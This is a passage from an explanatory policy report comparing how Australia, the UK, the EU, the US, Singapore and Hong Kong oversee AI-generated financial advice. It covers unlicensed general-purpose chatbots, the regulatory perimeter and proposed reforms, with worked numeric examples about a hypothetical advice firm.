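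Mallesons considers both regulators well equipped to take enforcement action over AI with their current powers. The firm says that using AI to replace or supplement human oversight may raise questions about whether a licensee has adequate risk management systems and adequate human and technological resources. ASIC has relied on general duties like these in cases against RI Advice and FIIG over poor computer security. Both companies admitted liability, so neither case shows how a court would decide a contested case about an AI adviser.

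New legislation looks unlikely to settle the matter soon, since in July 2026 the minister would not commit to the remaining advice reforms. The government had earlier proposed removing the safe harbour steps from the best interests duty. If it did, ABC would no longer have to prove that its model based every judgement on the client's circumstances, but it would lose its clearest statement of what a court would accept.

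### An adviser whom nobody can reprimand

Australia disciplines human advisers individually, through the Financial Services and Credit Panel. ASIC's *Financial advice update* (2026) describes an error that software could easily repeat. In August 2023, an adviser told two clients to move their superannuation to a new plan without noticing that their old funds included death and disability insurance, and the clients lost the cover. The adviser advised them twice more without noticing the error, which was not discovered until a year after the original advice. The panel reprimanded the adviser in March 2026.

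If ABC's model made the same mistake, ABC would owe the clients compensation and could face a civil penalty. But the company is legally the provider of the advice, so there would be no individual adviser for the panel to reprimand. The closest substitute is the responsible manager, whom ASIC can ban. In June 2026 it permanently banned Gerard Duffy, who had held that role at Brite Advisors, after finding that he had failed to disclose and manage conflicts of interest and lacked honesty and integrity. His case is very different from that of an honest manager who approved a model without understanding it.

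Banks, insurers and superannuation trustees are also subject to the Financial Accountability Regime. Each must name accountable persons, who have to take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious failures in their areas. Mallesons thinks failings in the use of AI could be grounds for alleging a breach. So if a bank and ABC offered clients the same tool, the bank would have a named executive with a specific legal duty, while ABC would have only its responsible manager and its directors' general duties.

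### The UK: named managers and good outcomes

The UK applies a regime of that kind to a much wider range of financial firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms give named people responsibility for key areas of the business, subject to the FCA's approval. If a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In Australia, by contrast, a provider that relies on the safe harbour must itself prove each step.

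The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes offering fair value and communicating so that people can make informed decisions. Separate suitability rules apply to investment advice.

In his review for the FCA, Mills used his five levels of autonomy to examine how well these regimes would work as AI does more by itself. The table gives his findings for three of the regimes. The last, operational resilience, requires firms to keep important services running through a disruption.

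| Regime | Levels 1 to 3: AI assists or recommends | Level 4: a human authorises | Level 5: a human only observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works, though at level 3 people may need to challenge the AI's output effectively | Accountability stays clear, but oversight gets harder | Meaningful human control is likely to be hard to evidence |
| Consumer Duty | Works, with questions about fair value and suitability at level 3 | Harder to show that customers understood and consented | Outcomes are hard to evidence, and the present consent model may not be enough |
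| Operational resilience | More complex from level 1, because firms share a few suppliers | One failure may hit many firms at once | Problems could spread faster than authorities can respond |

These judgements are based on 140 written submissions and many meetings. No firm argued for changing the accountability model, but this is only partly reassuring, because firms know the present system and have reasons to prefer it to an unknown one. Mills also sees personal accountability as a particular strength. A company in a technological race may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but its managers cannot as easily pass their own liability on to the company.

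Mills says the regime works at level 3 if people can challenge the output. An adviser who signs off each recommendation can do this, but in digital advice the client usually decides, so no one at ABC challenges the recommendation before the client acts on it. For ABC, a model that recommends portfolios to the public may therefore be closer to the difficult end of the table than its level suggests.

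At level 5, an agent may make thousands of small decisions for a client who agreed to the arrangement once, months earlier. Mills doubts that a single consent is enough. The client may also lose money before noticing anything wrong. The senior manager is still accountable but may struggle to show what they controlled, particularly if the model has drifted or another company has changed it.

In his third recommendation, Mills responds to this by asking the FCA to monitor how quickly firms move towards letting AI act, and to clarify what the Consumer Duty and the reasonable steps test require when AI acts. He also wants firms to have to show that their controls work in live use, because checking a model once before launch will not reveal what it does after it drifts. The FCA would then use evidence from supervision to decide whether any of the frameworks need changing, and it would speed up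 its own rulemaking. None of this is a new rule, and Mills thinks the existing framework is enough to carry it out.

### How the FCA responded

The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with a paper of good practice and areas for improvement, and a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. The FCA has taken six of Mills's seven recommendations, including the third, into its current work, leaving out only a proposed public service to help people with their finances. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the paper contains 20 short case studies, creates no new requirements and lets each firm decide what is proportionate.

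Several of the FCA's points resemble those in RG 255. The FCA wants firms to define when a human must step in, monitor live results and manage suppliers closely enough to plan for model updates. It also wants human oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise. ASIC gave a similar warning about reviews of advice in 2016.

The two regulators differ more on what staff must understand. ASIC wants firms to have staff who know the rules behind the algorithm. The FCA accepts that firms may be unable to explain a complex system in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The FCA even criticises firms that focus on explaining how a model works but neglect to show that customers get good outcomes. Customers should know when a firm is using AI, what part it plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong.

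The FCA still expects firms to explain their decisions, even though this seems to permit models nobody can read. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* lists several marks of a responsible firm, including controls that ensure decisions can be explained. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025) reports that David Geale, an FCA executive director, described explainability as non-negotiable in 2025, particularly where decisions affect consumers. The two positions are compatible if a firm can explain a decision without explaining the model. ABC might tell a client, "We suggested repaying your card first because it costs you 20% a year," but it would still have to test whether the interest rate affected the model's choice.

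The UK approach suits learning systems better than ASIC's wording does, because firms can measure outcomes without a list of rules. But it relies on testing, which is slow for some outcomes. A firm can check within a week whether a chatbot's letter is clear, and one firm in the FCA's examples tested the clarity of AI-refined replies to complaints on a sample of consumers. Retirement advice can't be judged that quickly, so in the meantime a firm has to use another standard, such as whether the customer was asked the right questions.

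The FCA found that some firms had put AI tools into use before setting up clear governance, so staff had no clear route for raising risks when they appeared. Others lacked a formal process for testing and approving uses of AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) also describes better examples, including an independent ethics panel that reviewed proposed uses before launch and a live list of signs of vulnerability that a chatbot used to identify when a customer might need a human adviser.

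The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. If ABC's permission program blocks an order for mining shares, the client loses nothing, and one blocked order is probably not significant. A thousand in a week would suggest a fault in the model, and other firms that rent it would benefit from a warning.

In November, the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). At the end of the month, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA had also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and had set out more examples of good and poor practice.

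Most British firms still seem to be using agents in ways that Mills thinks the present regime can handle. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports the results of a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. The survey describes only the firms that took part, but it helps explain why the FCA is in no hurry. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that month that the priority was to make full use of existing powers.

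### Are general duties too vague?

Rathi's main argument against AI-specific rules is that the technology changes every three to six months. A rule about decision trees would already look dated, and RG 255 shows that even guidance can become outdated. General duties also prevent firms from escaping responsibility by choosing a technology that the rule-writers hadn't thought of. Firms told Mills they didn't want the system changed but did want clarity about how to apply it.

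When the FCA consulted on its mortgage rules in 2025, some respondents wanted defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability for AI-generated advice. The FCA replied that the Consumer Duty and the accountability regime could already handle the risks (Tuahene, 2025, *Consumer Duty and SM&CR already able to manage AI advice risks*). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said that the October paper "shines little light on regulatory expectations", according to the summary of Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

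His complaint is easy to understand from a senior manager's position. Suppose a British firm gives a million pieces of advice a year, and its supplier replaces the model. Reviewers check 300 pieces of the new model's advice and find no defects, so the manager approves the change. Three months later the firm discovers that 0.5% of the new model's advice is defective, so about 1,250 clients have received bad advice.

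It is debatable whether the manager took reasonable steps. At that defect rate, a sample of 300 could easily contain no defects. A sample of 3,000 would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but would have taken 1,500 hours to check instead of 150. The manager could point to a documented test, a sensible sample and an approval on file. The FCA could reply that a firm giving a million pieces of advice a year has the resources to spend more than 150 hours on checks. Both arguments are credible, and the manager couldn't tell beforehand from a general duty to take reasonable steps which one would succeed.

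A fixed number of reviews would also create problems. Three thousand may be too few for pension transfers and far too many for a tool that suggests how to split $500 between two savings accounts. Firms would also be tempted to stop at the required number. The FCA's compromise is to publish examples and keep updating them, which should at least prevent them from becoming outdated, as RG 255 did. More specific examples are more useful, and a manager in this position would want one with numbers.

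In December 2025 Rathi said that the FCA would intervene only in cases of "egregious failures that are not dealt with". This gives firms room to experiment and correct their mistakes, but some of the harm from automated advice consists of small losses spread across many clients. In Betterment's largest group of affected clients, the average loss was $76. Few people would call that egregious, though the losses added up to a large sum.

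### The European Union: an oversight article that misses investment advice

The European Union has a detailed law on AI, but its rules on human oversight mostly do not apply to investment advice. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Nearly all of these requirements would be familiar to a compliance officer at ABC.

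The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not investment advice. A bank that uses AI to score an applicant for a €2,000 loan therefore comes under Article 14, while a firm whose AI advises someone on investing €400,000 does not, unless its tool also does one of the listed things. The list makes more sense as a way to stop machines from shutting people out of essential services than as a way to protect people from large losses. Lawmakers could also point out that investment advice already had its own rules. The European Commission can add uses to the list. Under a separate article, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot.

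Those older rules require a firm that recommends investments to find out about the client's knowledge, finances and goals, including how much loss the client can bear, and to recommend only what is suitable. Under a 2017 EU regulation, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for the suitability assessment.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, also says in its suitability guidelines that staff who help define the algorithms should understand the rationale, risks and rules behind them. This is nearly ASIC's wording, and it has the same problem when a model has no written rules. In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA said that a firm's management body is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and should have an appropriate understanding of how the firm uses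 AI. It also warned about staff using public chatbots without their managers' knowledge. Like ASIC and the FCA, ESMA applied the existing duties and proposed no new ones.

### The United States, Singapore and Hong Kong

In the United States, investment advisers, including automated ones, are fiduciaries, so they owe their clients duties of care and loyalty. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a more specific rule for firms that use predictive technology to interact with investors. It would have required them to eliminate or neutralise any conflict of interest that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. Firms would have had to examine their technology for such conflicts, which is hard when nobody can understand how the model works. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to cover ordinary software. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving the general duties in place.

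FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, also supervises brokers, and it too describes its rules as technology-neutral. Firms must have a system for supervising their business, including any part done by AI. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA drew attention to agents that act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and to chains of reasoning that are hard to trace afterwards. Mills raises similar worries about his upper levels.

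The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published guidelines on digital advice in 2018. They make a firm's board and senior managers responsible for governing its advice tool and call for staff competent to review the tool's algorithms. In November 2025, MAS proposed broader guidelines for all financial institutions on managing AI risk, including risk from generative AI and AI agents.

Hong Kong went furthest in asking for human review. In November 2024 its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) told licensed firms that using a language model to give clients investment advice or recommendations was high-risk. The extra safeguards it expects include having a person check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. ABC would have to hire hundreds of reviewers to approve every piece of advice. A firm could comply by having the model draft advice for human advisers,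 but that would no longer be digital advice in the sense used here. Hong Kong's position is the clearest of the six because it rules out much of what would make the service cheap.

### Who answers for the advice

The table includes both laws and regulators' expectations, and a firm can sometimes meet those expectations in another way. "Personally liable" includes bans and other disciplinary action as well as fines.

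| Place | Who must understand what | Who must review | Who can be personally liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | At least one person must have a general understanding of the technology, and staff must know the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithm | A suitably qualified person, on a sample of the advice | Responsible managers, whom ASIC can ban; accountable persons at banks, insurers and superannuation trustees |
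| United Kingdom | Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their own areas | Trained overseers, with set triggers for stepping in | The senior manager for the area, if the FCA shows a failure to take reasonable steps |
| European Union | The management body must understand how the firm uses AI, and staff who define algorithms must know the reasoning behind them | Staff able to understand and review automated advice | Responsible board members, under national law |
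| United States | The adviser must understand the client's objectives well enough to give advice in the client's best interest | A compliance programme under a chief compliance officer; supervisors at brokers | Supervisors who fail to supervise reasonably |
| Singapore | The board and senior managers must understand the tool's risks, and competent staff must understand its method | Staff who test the algorithm and check the quality of advice | Senior managers and others whom MAS can bar from the industry |
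| Hong Kong | Staff must understand how the algorithms work | A person, before advice from a language model reaches the client | Responsible officers and managers, whom the SFC can discipline |

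## What happens when people ask a chatbot that no licence covers?

Nobody in that table is clearly responsible for what a general-purpose chatbot tells people about money. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will discuss almost any subject, and regulators don't treat the companies behind them as financial advisers. A client who asks one of these chatbots instead of ABC is therefore not owed most of the duties a licensee would have.

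### What the client loses

Suppose the $7,500 client asks a chatbot, mentions "getting on top of" a $3,000 card debt, and follows its suggestion to put everything into ETFs. As before, overlooking the debt costs the client about $420 over a year. The client would be in a different position afterwards than if ABC had given the same advice.

| Protection in Australia | Client of ABC | User of a general-purpose chatbot |
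|---|---|---|
| Suitability | ABC must act in the client's best interests and give appropriate advice | No such duty that a regulator enforces in practice |
| Records | ABC keeps seven years of records showing how it met the duty | The chat history, if the user or supplier keeps it |
| Complaints | A free ombudsman service, which ABC must join | The supplier's customer service, then the courts |
| Compensation | ABC pays; if it has failed, a last-resort scheme may pay up to $150,000 | Whatever the user can win under general law |
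| Faults that affect many people | ABC reports to ASIC within 30 days and contacts clients | No duty under advice law to find the people affected |

In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints and the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay when an authorised firm has failed.

Consumer and data protection law still give chatbot users some rights, so a supplier that misled people about its product could be liable. But to recover the $420 loss, the client would have to show that the supplier broke a legal duty and that this caused the loss, and a lawyer would charge more than $420 to review the case.

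The harm may also outlast the conversation. Debt advice charities and other consumer bodies told Mills about people who had received incorrect information from general-purpose AI and then needed advisers to steer them back to a safer course. He connects this with the continued influence effect, in which misinformation keeps shaping people's decisions after it has been corrected.

### How many people ask, and what they believe

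Survey figures vary widely because the surveys asked different groups different questions. ASIC's *Moneysmart publishes tips on using AI for financial issues* reports Australian research on Gen Z, roughly people born from 1997 to 2012. In the UK, EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) gives the samples behind an October speech by the FCA's Jessica Rusu. One, a survey of 5,026 people, appears to be the one Mills used. The other is the subject of the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. Lloyds Banking Group's figure comes from ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*.

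| Reported by | Who answered | Use | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | Gen Z Australians | 18% use AI platforms for financial information and guidance | 64% trust AI platforms for money advice, including 16% who trust them completely |
| Mills and EconoTimes | 5,026 UK consumers of financial services, April 2026 | 20% would probably or definitely use AI that acts by itself within set limits | About 26% trust general-purpose tools for financial advice |
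| FCA | 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who own or would consider investments, July 2026 | Four in five of the less experienced have used AI for help with investing | 56% trust AI tools, against 47% for TV and radio |
| ITPro, citing Lloyds | UK adults, 2025 | 56% had used AI for financial advice in the past year | Not given |

ASIC's announcement gives no sample size and doesn't specify whether the 64% is a share of all Gen Z respondents or only of those who use AI. If it is a share of all Gen Z respondents, far more of them trust these tools with money questions than have tried them.

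Only 9% of UK adults take professional financial advice in a given year. The FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people, according to Mondaq's *FCA PS25/22*. This shortfall is known as the advice gap. Among people with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% held three-quarters or more of that money in cash.

Someone who asked ChatGPT what an index fund is might well have told Lloyds that they used AI for financial advice, whereas the 9% went to a professional. Lloyds' figure therefore doesn't show that six times as many people get advice from AI as from advisers. Mills's researchers also found that 45% of consumers said they saw no benefit in using AI for day-to-day money management.

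People seem to understand the accuracy of chatbots better than their legal status. In the FCA's July survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% knew they should check its sources. Yet 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation from the official schemes if AI advice went wrong. In the larger survey, researchers described someone getting advice on investment options from a general-purpose tool, and only 40% of people correctly answered that there was no formal route for recourse. (COVER reports the 40% as a share of people who use AI for advice, but Mills's wording fits the broader reading.)

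Most chatbot users already know that AI can make mistakes, but many don't know that nobody will compensate them for losses those mistakes cause. Warnings on chatbots would be more informative if they included this.

### One conversation, two legal definitions

The line between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that don't is called the regulatory perimeter. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), by a Gibraltar law firm, points out that a chatbot can move from education through guidance to advice in one conversation. Suppose the $7,500 client's conversation goes like this:

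1. The client asks what an ETF is, and the chatbot explains.
2. The client asks what people do with spare cash. The chatbot lists the advantages and drawbacks of repaying debt, saving and investing.
3. The client describes the card debt, the eight-year horizon and their attitude to losses, and asks what to do. The chatbot suggests clearing the card and putting the other $4,500 into share ETFs.
4. The client asks which ETF, and the chatbot names one.

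Under British law, anyone who carries on a regulated activity as a business needs authorisation. Regulated activities include advising someone on the merits of buying, selling or holding a *particular* investment. The advice is a personal recommendation if the adviser presents it as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances. Authorised firms generally need permission to advise only if they make personal recommendations, but for an unauthorised business, less personal advice about a particular investment can also be a regulated activity.

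Australia's section 766B also covers opinions about a *class* of products, so its definition catches the conversation earlier.

| Stage | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is an ETF? | Education | Factual information |
| 2. What are the options? | Guidance | Factual information, or general advice if the answer favours a type of product |
| 3. What should I do? | Probably not investment advice, because no fund is named, though the part about the card could be debt counselling, a separate regulated activity | Probably personal advice, because ETFs are a class of product and the answer uses the client's circumstances |
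| 4. Which ETF? | Has the content of a personal recommendation | Has the content of personal advice |

A standard disclaimer probably wouldn't change the answer in Australia. In 2021 the High Court held that companies in the Westpac group had given personal advice when their staff phoned customers and encouraged them to combine their superannuation accounts. The staff had said the advice was general, but a reasonable person might still have expected them to have considered the customer's objectives. Someone who has just typed their debts and goals into a chatbot has even more reason to expect that.

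In the UK, the content of an answer is only half of the test. The supplier must also give the advice by way of business, which Hassans calls an open question for chatbots. For investment advice, the supplier must be carrying on a business of giving it. A supplier can argue that its business is general software, that it never intended to advise on investments, and that money questions are a tiny part of what people ask. The opposing argument is about scale. If a chatbot handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 1,000 reached stage 4, it would make 36.5 million recommendations a year, compared with ABC's million pieces of advice.

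Australian law raises a similar doubt. A supplier needs a licence only if it carries on a financial services business. Section 961(6) makes whoever offers personal advice through a computer program responsible for that advice, which describes ABC exactly. A chatbot supplier could argue that it offers conversation and that the user turned the conversation into advice. A court might not accept this argument from a company that knows how many of its users ask about money.

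### Do chatbot suppliers already need authorisation?

The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots unregulated because their suppliers haven't set them up to help people with financial advice. A tool built specifically to give such advice would probably fall within its remit.

The British lawyer Fatchett and his colleagues asked several widely available models for specific financial advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he disputes the FCA's conclusion, arguing that it "deserves serious scrutiny", though he acknowledges legal complications.

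His challenge is serious because the FCA's own statements are hard to reconcile. According to Legal 500, Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October that tools giving general information rather than an individualised recommendation are outside regulation. That describes the first two stages of the conversation but not the fourth. In November, the FCA told companies planning AI agents that what matters is the activity an agent performs. If the same test applied to chatbots, it would be hard to explain why naming an ETF for a particular client is outside regulation merely because the chatbot also has other uses.

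The FCA's position is easier to defend on practical grounds. If every model that might name a fund needed authorisation, suppliers would probably train their models to refuse money questions, as Hassans predicts. People would also lose the explanations in stages 1 and 2, which are useful and carry less risk. Hassans also rejects leaving things as they are, because a very widely used source of personal financial help would offer no protection.

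Regulated and unregulated services are harder to tell apart when they appear on the same screen. Some financial firms have put apps inside ChatGPT, and Mills warns that consumers may not know whether the firm, the model's supplier or the platform is responsible when something goes wrong.

### The perimeter review

According to CNA's *Britain should consider regulating AI models, FCA official says*, Mills recommended on 6 July 2026 that the FCA consider, within three to six months, whether to "secure and adapt" the perimeter by reviewing the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose models. He did not ask the FCA to extend the perimeter immediately. The review would examine how far people rely on these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could follow.

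This is one of the six recommendations the FCA has included in its current work, but the FCA had apparently published no findings by early December. Its public statements suggest that it is reluctant to expand its remit. In her October speech, Rusu said the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to clarify where the boundary already lies, COVER reports. She asked suppliers of general-purpose tools for clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers, but set no deadline. Rathi said the perimeter may eventually have to move, but that this is a question for society and Parliament.

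The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications, published a letter to ministers about personal AI agents on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). The FCA followed with its own statement on 24 November. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it, and its agents may need authorisation if they give financial advice, arrange credit, promote financial products or make payments. The FCA said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It also acknowledged that these questions can be complex where a language model relies on personalised context, as the chatbot does in stage 3.

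The statement came in the same week that Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK. In the United States, Muse can see users' bank balances, investments and mortgage details and give personalised financial guidance. It has had more than 10 million downloads since its American launch in September. The British version can renew car insurance and chase refunds, but Meta left out the bank connection and personalised guidance. The company wants to connect Muse to UK banking services after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). So the limits on what a firm can offer without a licence influence what a large supplier launches, at least when a feature is plainly financial.

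A product can also move into regulated activity after its launch. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending and later starts recommending credit products. That could be credit broking, which needs authorisation. Because suppliers update their products often, a legal opinion given at launch may soon be out of date.

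### What this does to licensed firms

Chatbots compete with ABC for clients. They answer immediately, often for free, and don't have to ask the questions that ABC asks to show it made reasonable inquiries. UKCFA's *ai and retail investment*, from the trade body for British crowdfunding firms, warns that regulated firms could use AI "responsibly and lose traction with investors". Its members would benefit from weaker competition, as would the banks that have asked the FCA to scrutinise chatbot advice, but the problem they describe could still be real.

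Suppose that 20,000 people use licensed digital advice and 1% of it is faulty, while 4% of chatbot advice is faulty (all these figures are invented). The licensed clients receive 200 pieces of faulty advice. Stricter duties then halve the licensed rate to 0.5%, but also make the service slower and more expensive, so some clients leave for chatbots. Let *d* be the old licensed rate, *e* the new one and *c* the chatbot rate. The total amount of faulty advice rises if the share of clients who leave is greater than:

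(*d* − *e*) / (*c* − *e*)

In this example, the break-even share is 0.5/3.5, or one in seven. If 2,857 clients leave for chatbots, they receive about 114 pieces of faulty advice and the 17,143 who stay receive about 86, which adds up to the original 200. Better chatbots weaken this objection to strict duties. If only 1.5% of chatbot advice were faulty, half the clients could leave before the total rose.

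Looser duties could draw people away from chatbots but make licensed advice worse. If they raised the rate of faulty licensed advice from 1% to 1.5%, the existing 20,000 clients would receive 100 more pieces of faulty advice. To make up for that, licensed firms would have to attract 4,000 people who would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Nobody knows the real rates or how many people would switch. Counting faults also leaves out compensation. ABC's clients can claim it and chatbot users generally cannot, so a client who moves to an equally accurate chatbot is still worse off. Someone who moves from no advice to a chatbot may be better off even without that protection.

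The UK loosened its rules slightly in April 2026. Authorised firms with a new permission can now offer targeted support, which means ready-made suggestions for groups of people in similar circumstances. It is a one-off service, and the firm doesn't have to assess each person's full situation. An unlicensed chatbot can still be more personal than this service, because it will tailor its answer to the individual.

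Unlicensed tools can also affect the advice that licensed firms give. A client might have an AI agent fill in ABC's questionnaire, and the agent could guess that the client would stay invested through a market fall. ABC would then apply its rules correctly but base its advice on the agent's guess. The FCA now expects firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do.

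Careful technology companies face the same competitive problem as ABC. Meta is holding back personalised guidance in the UK while it talks to regulators. Meanwhile, a British user who wants that guidance can copy a bank balance into an ordinary chatbot, which in the FCA's view needs no authorisation to answer.

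## What could regulators and firms change?

Stricter duties can drive ABC's clients to chatbots that offer them little protection, so we have to judge each proposed change partly by its effect on access.

Many of the proposals go back to Tom Baker, an American law professor, and Benedict Dellaert, a Dutch professor of business economics. Baker and Dellaert (2018), in *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry*, argued that a well-designed robo-adviser should be at least as competent and honest as a typical human. They didn't think regulators could assume good design, because the companies that build or buy these tools may profit from steering clients to the wrong products. They wanted regulators to hire people who could assess the tools, including data scientists and psychologists. This would be worth the cost because one assessment covers all of a tool's clients, whereas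 human advisers have to be assessed one by one. (Both had ties to the industry. Baker co-founded a company that makes insurance robo-advisers, and Dellaert sat on the supervisory board of an online insurance broker.)

They left out learning systems because robo-advisers hardly used them at the time. Most of the changes below are meant either to restore rules that people can read or to cope without such rules.

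| Change | Weakness it mainly repairs | What it costs clients |
|---|---|---|
| Rules choose the advice and a model does the talking | Explanation, testing | Less flexible advice |
| Narrow uses come first | Testing | A wait, longest for people with complicated needs |
| Proof of safety replaces understanding | Explanation, testing | Higher fees, perhaps fewer small firms |
| Managers need more expertise and have defined steps to take | Review, control | Higher fees, mostly at small firms |
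| Firms compensate clients regardless of fault | Control, by repairing harm | Higher fees for complex advice |
| Suppliers have duties too | Testing, control | Higher model prices, perhaps fewer models |
| Regulators bar uses that a firm can't control | Control | Loss of some services |

### Let rules make the recommendation

With a conversational front end, ABC's five rules would still choose the portfolio, and the language model would only fill in a form. Form-filling is much easier to test than advice, because people can usually agree on whether a client said they had card debt. When the supplier replaced the model, ABC would need to retest how the new one filled in the form, but not how the rules chose the portfolio.

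The industry proposal to connect general chatbots to specialist regulated systems would divide the work in a similar way. Some British firms are testing a related idea, neurosymbolic AI, which combines symbolic reasoning with machine learning, according to The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026). The firms may not be using it for advice.

The client with $7,500 says they are "getting on top of" a $3,000 card debt. If the model can't determine whether the client carries the debt from month to month, the software asks. The client says yes, and rule 3 ends the session with information about repaying the card. This prevents the bad recommendation, which would cost the client about $420 over a year.

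The model might instead record "no debt". Suppose it does this for 5% of clients who mention debt vaguely, and four in five of those clients notice the mistake when ABC shows them their recorded answers. About 1% of the clients who mention debt vaguely would still get a portfolio they shouldn't have. In the earlier example where a model made the whole decision, it failed to turn away 30% of such clients.

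ABC's original rules would still have missed the client's casual work and lack of savings. The model could list any relevant facts that had no place on the form. If 30 clients a month mentioned casual work, staff would know which rule to add.

Critics can fairly object that no list of rules covers the variety of people's lives, so this design will limit advice as models improve. The $7,500 client might do best to pay off the card and invest the other $4,500, but under the rules ABC can only refuse to advise them. This objection is strong for retirement planning but weaker for a choice between three portfolios, where a more sophisticated model may have little to add. ABC can also write new rules for the situations in which it most often turns people away.

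A model can also undermine good rules by the way it presents their result. Baker and Dellaert point out that the order and framing of options strongly affect what people choose. In *Regulating Robo Advice for Consumers*, Dellaert, Baker and Johnson want firms to show that the strength of their guidance matches the accuracy of their algorithms. ABC's model shouldn't call Balanced "perfect for you" after only two answers. Fixed wording for the recommendation would avoid most of this problem.

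### Permit narrow uses first

Baker and Dellaert reason that the harm from bad advice depends on how many people it affects, how likely it is and how severe the consequences are. A regulator could use the same three factors to decide how many people a new tool may advise. Let *N* be the number of clients, *L* the average loss from a defective piece of advice, and *H* the largest total loss the regulator is willing to risk. If *n* random reviews find no defects, the 3/*n* rule means that the total loss is probably below *N* × (3/*n*) × *L*. To keep this within *H*, the firm can serve at most:

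*N* = (*H* × *n*) / (3 × *L*)

Suppose the regulator will risk $50,000. If a mistake costs $420 on average, ABC could advise about 11,900 people after 300 clean reviews, or about 119,000 after 3,000. For retirement advice, where a mistake might cost $20,000, ABC could advise only 250 people after 300 clean reviews. These limits would halve if reviewers caught only half the defects.

The UK is running small trials of AI in financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority's *FS25/5* (2025) records 67 responses to its proposal for AI Live Testing, which helps firms try out AI under the regulator's supervision. According to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*, the first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander and looked at uses such as resolving debts and financial advice.

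Eight more firms, including Barclays and UBS, started testing in April 2026. Their projects include payments by AI agents and AI-enabled targeted support for investments (FCA, 2026). Advai, a London company, provides technical help. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials involve real customers in a controlled live market. They can therefore provide evidence that tests on invented clients cannot. Firms at an earlier stage can use the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which offers computing power, data and AI tools (FOW, 2026).

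However, the FCA doesn't plan to publish its evaluation until the first quarter of 2027, at least nine months after the second group started, and firms may have replaced their models by then. Some of the evidence will still be useful after that, such as whether staff noticed faults and could stop the system. A regulator could also return a firm to serving fewer clients whenever its model changed.

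Computer Weekly's *More finance firms join FCA's AI testing initiative* reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public to potentially serious harm. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected this description of the Bank and said it had invested heavily in analysing the risks.

The committee's criticism is relevant to live testing because the scheme is voluntary, so it can't limit harm from firms that don't take part. Compulsory stages would limit that harm, but people with complicated finances would probably wait longest for better advice, and they may have the most to gain from it.

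### Require proof of safety

ASIC expects ABC's staff to know the rules behind its algorithm. A regulator could instead require ABC to prove that its advice is safe enough. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) shows some support for this. Several participants said that understanding how inputs lead to outputs was no longer a tenable or fully effective way to validate increasingly complex models. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They may be right, even though firms have an obvious interest in dropping a duty they can't meet.

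The evidence Baker and Dellaert would have regulators ask for includes:

- an explanation of the model, the data behind it and the outcomes it aims for;
- evidence that it performs as designed;
- how its creators measure success and what they do in response;
- which alternatives they considered and rejected.

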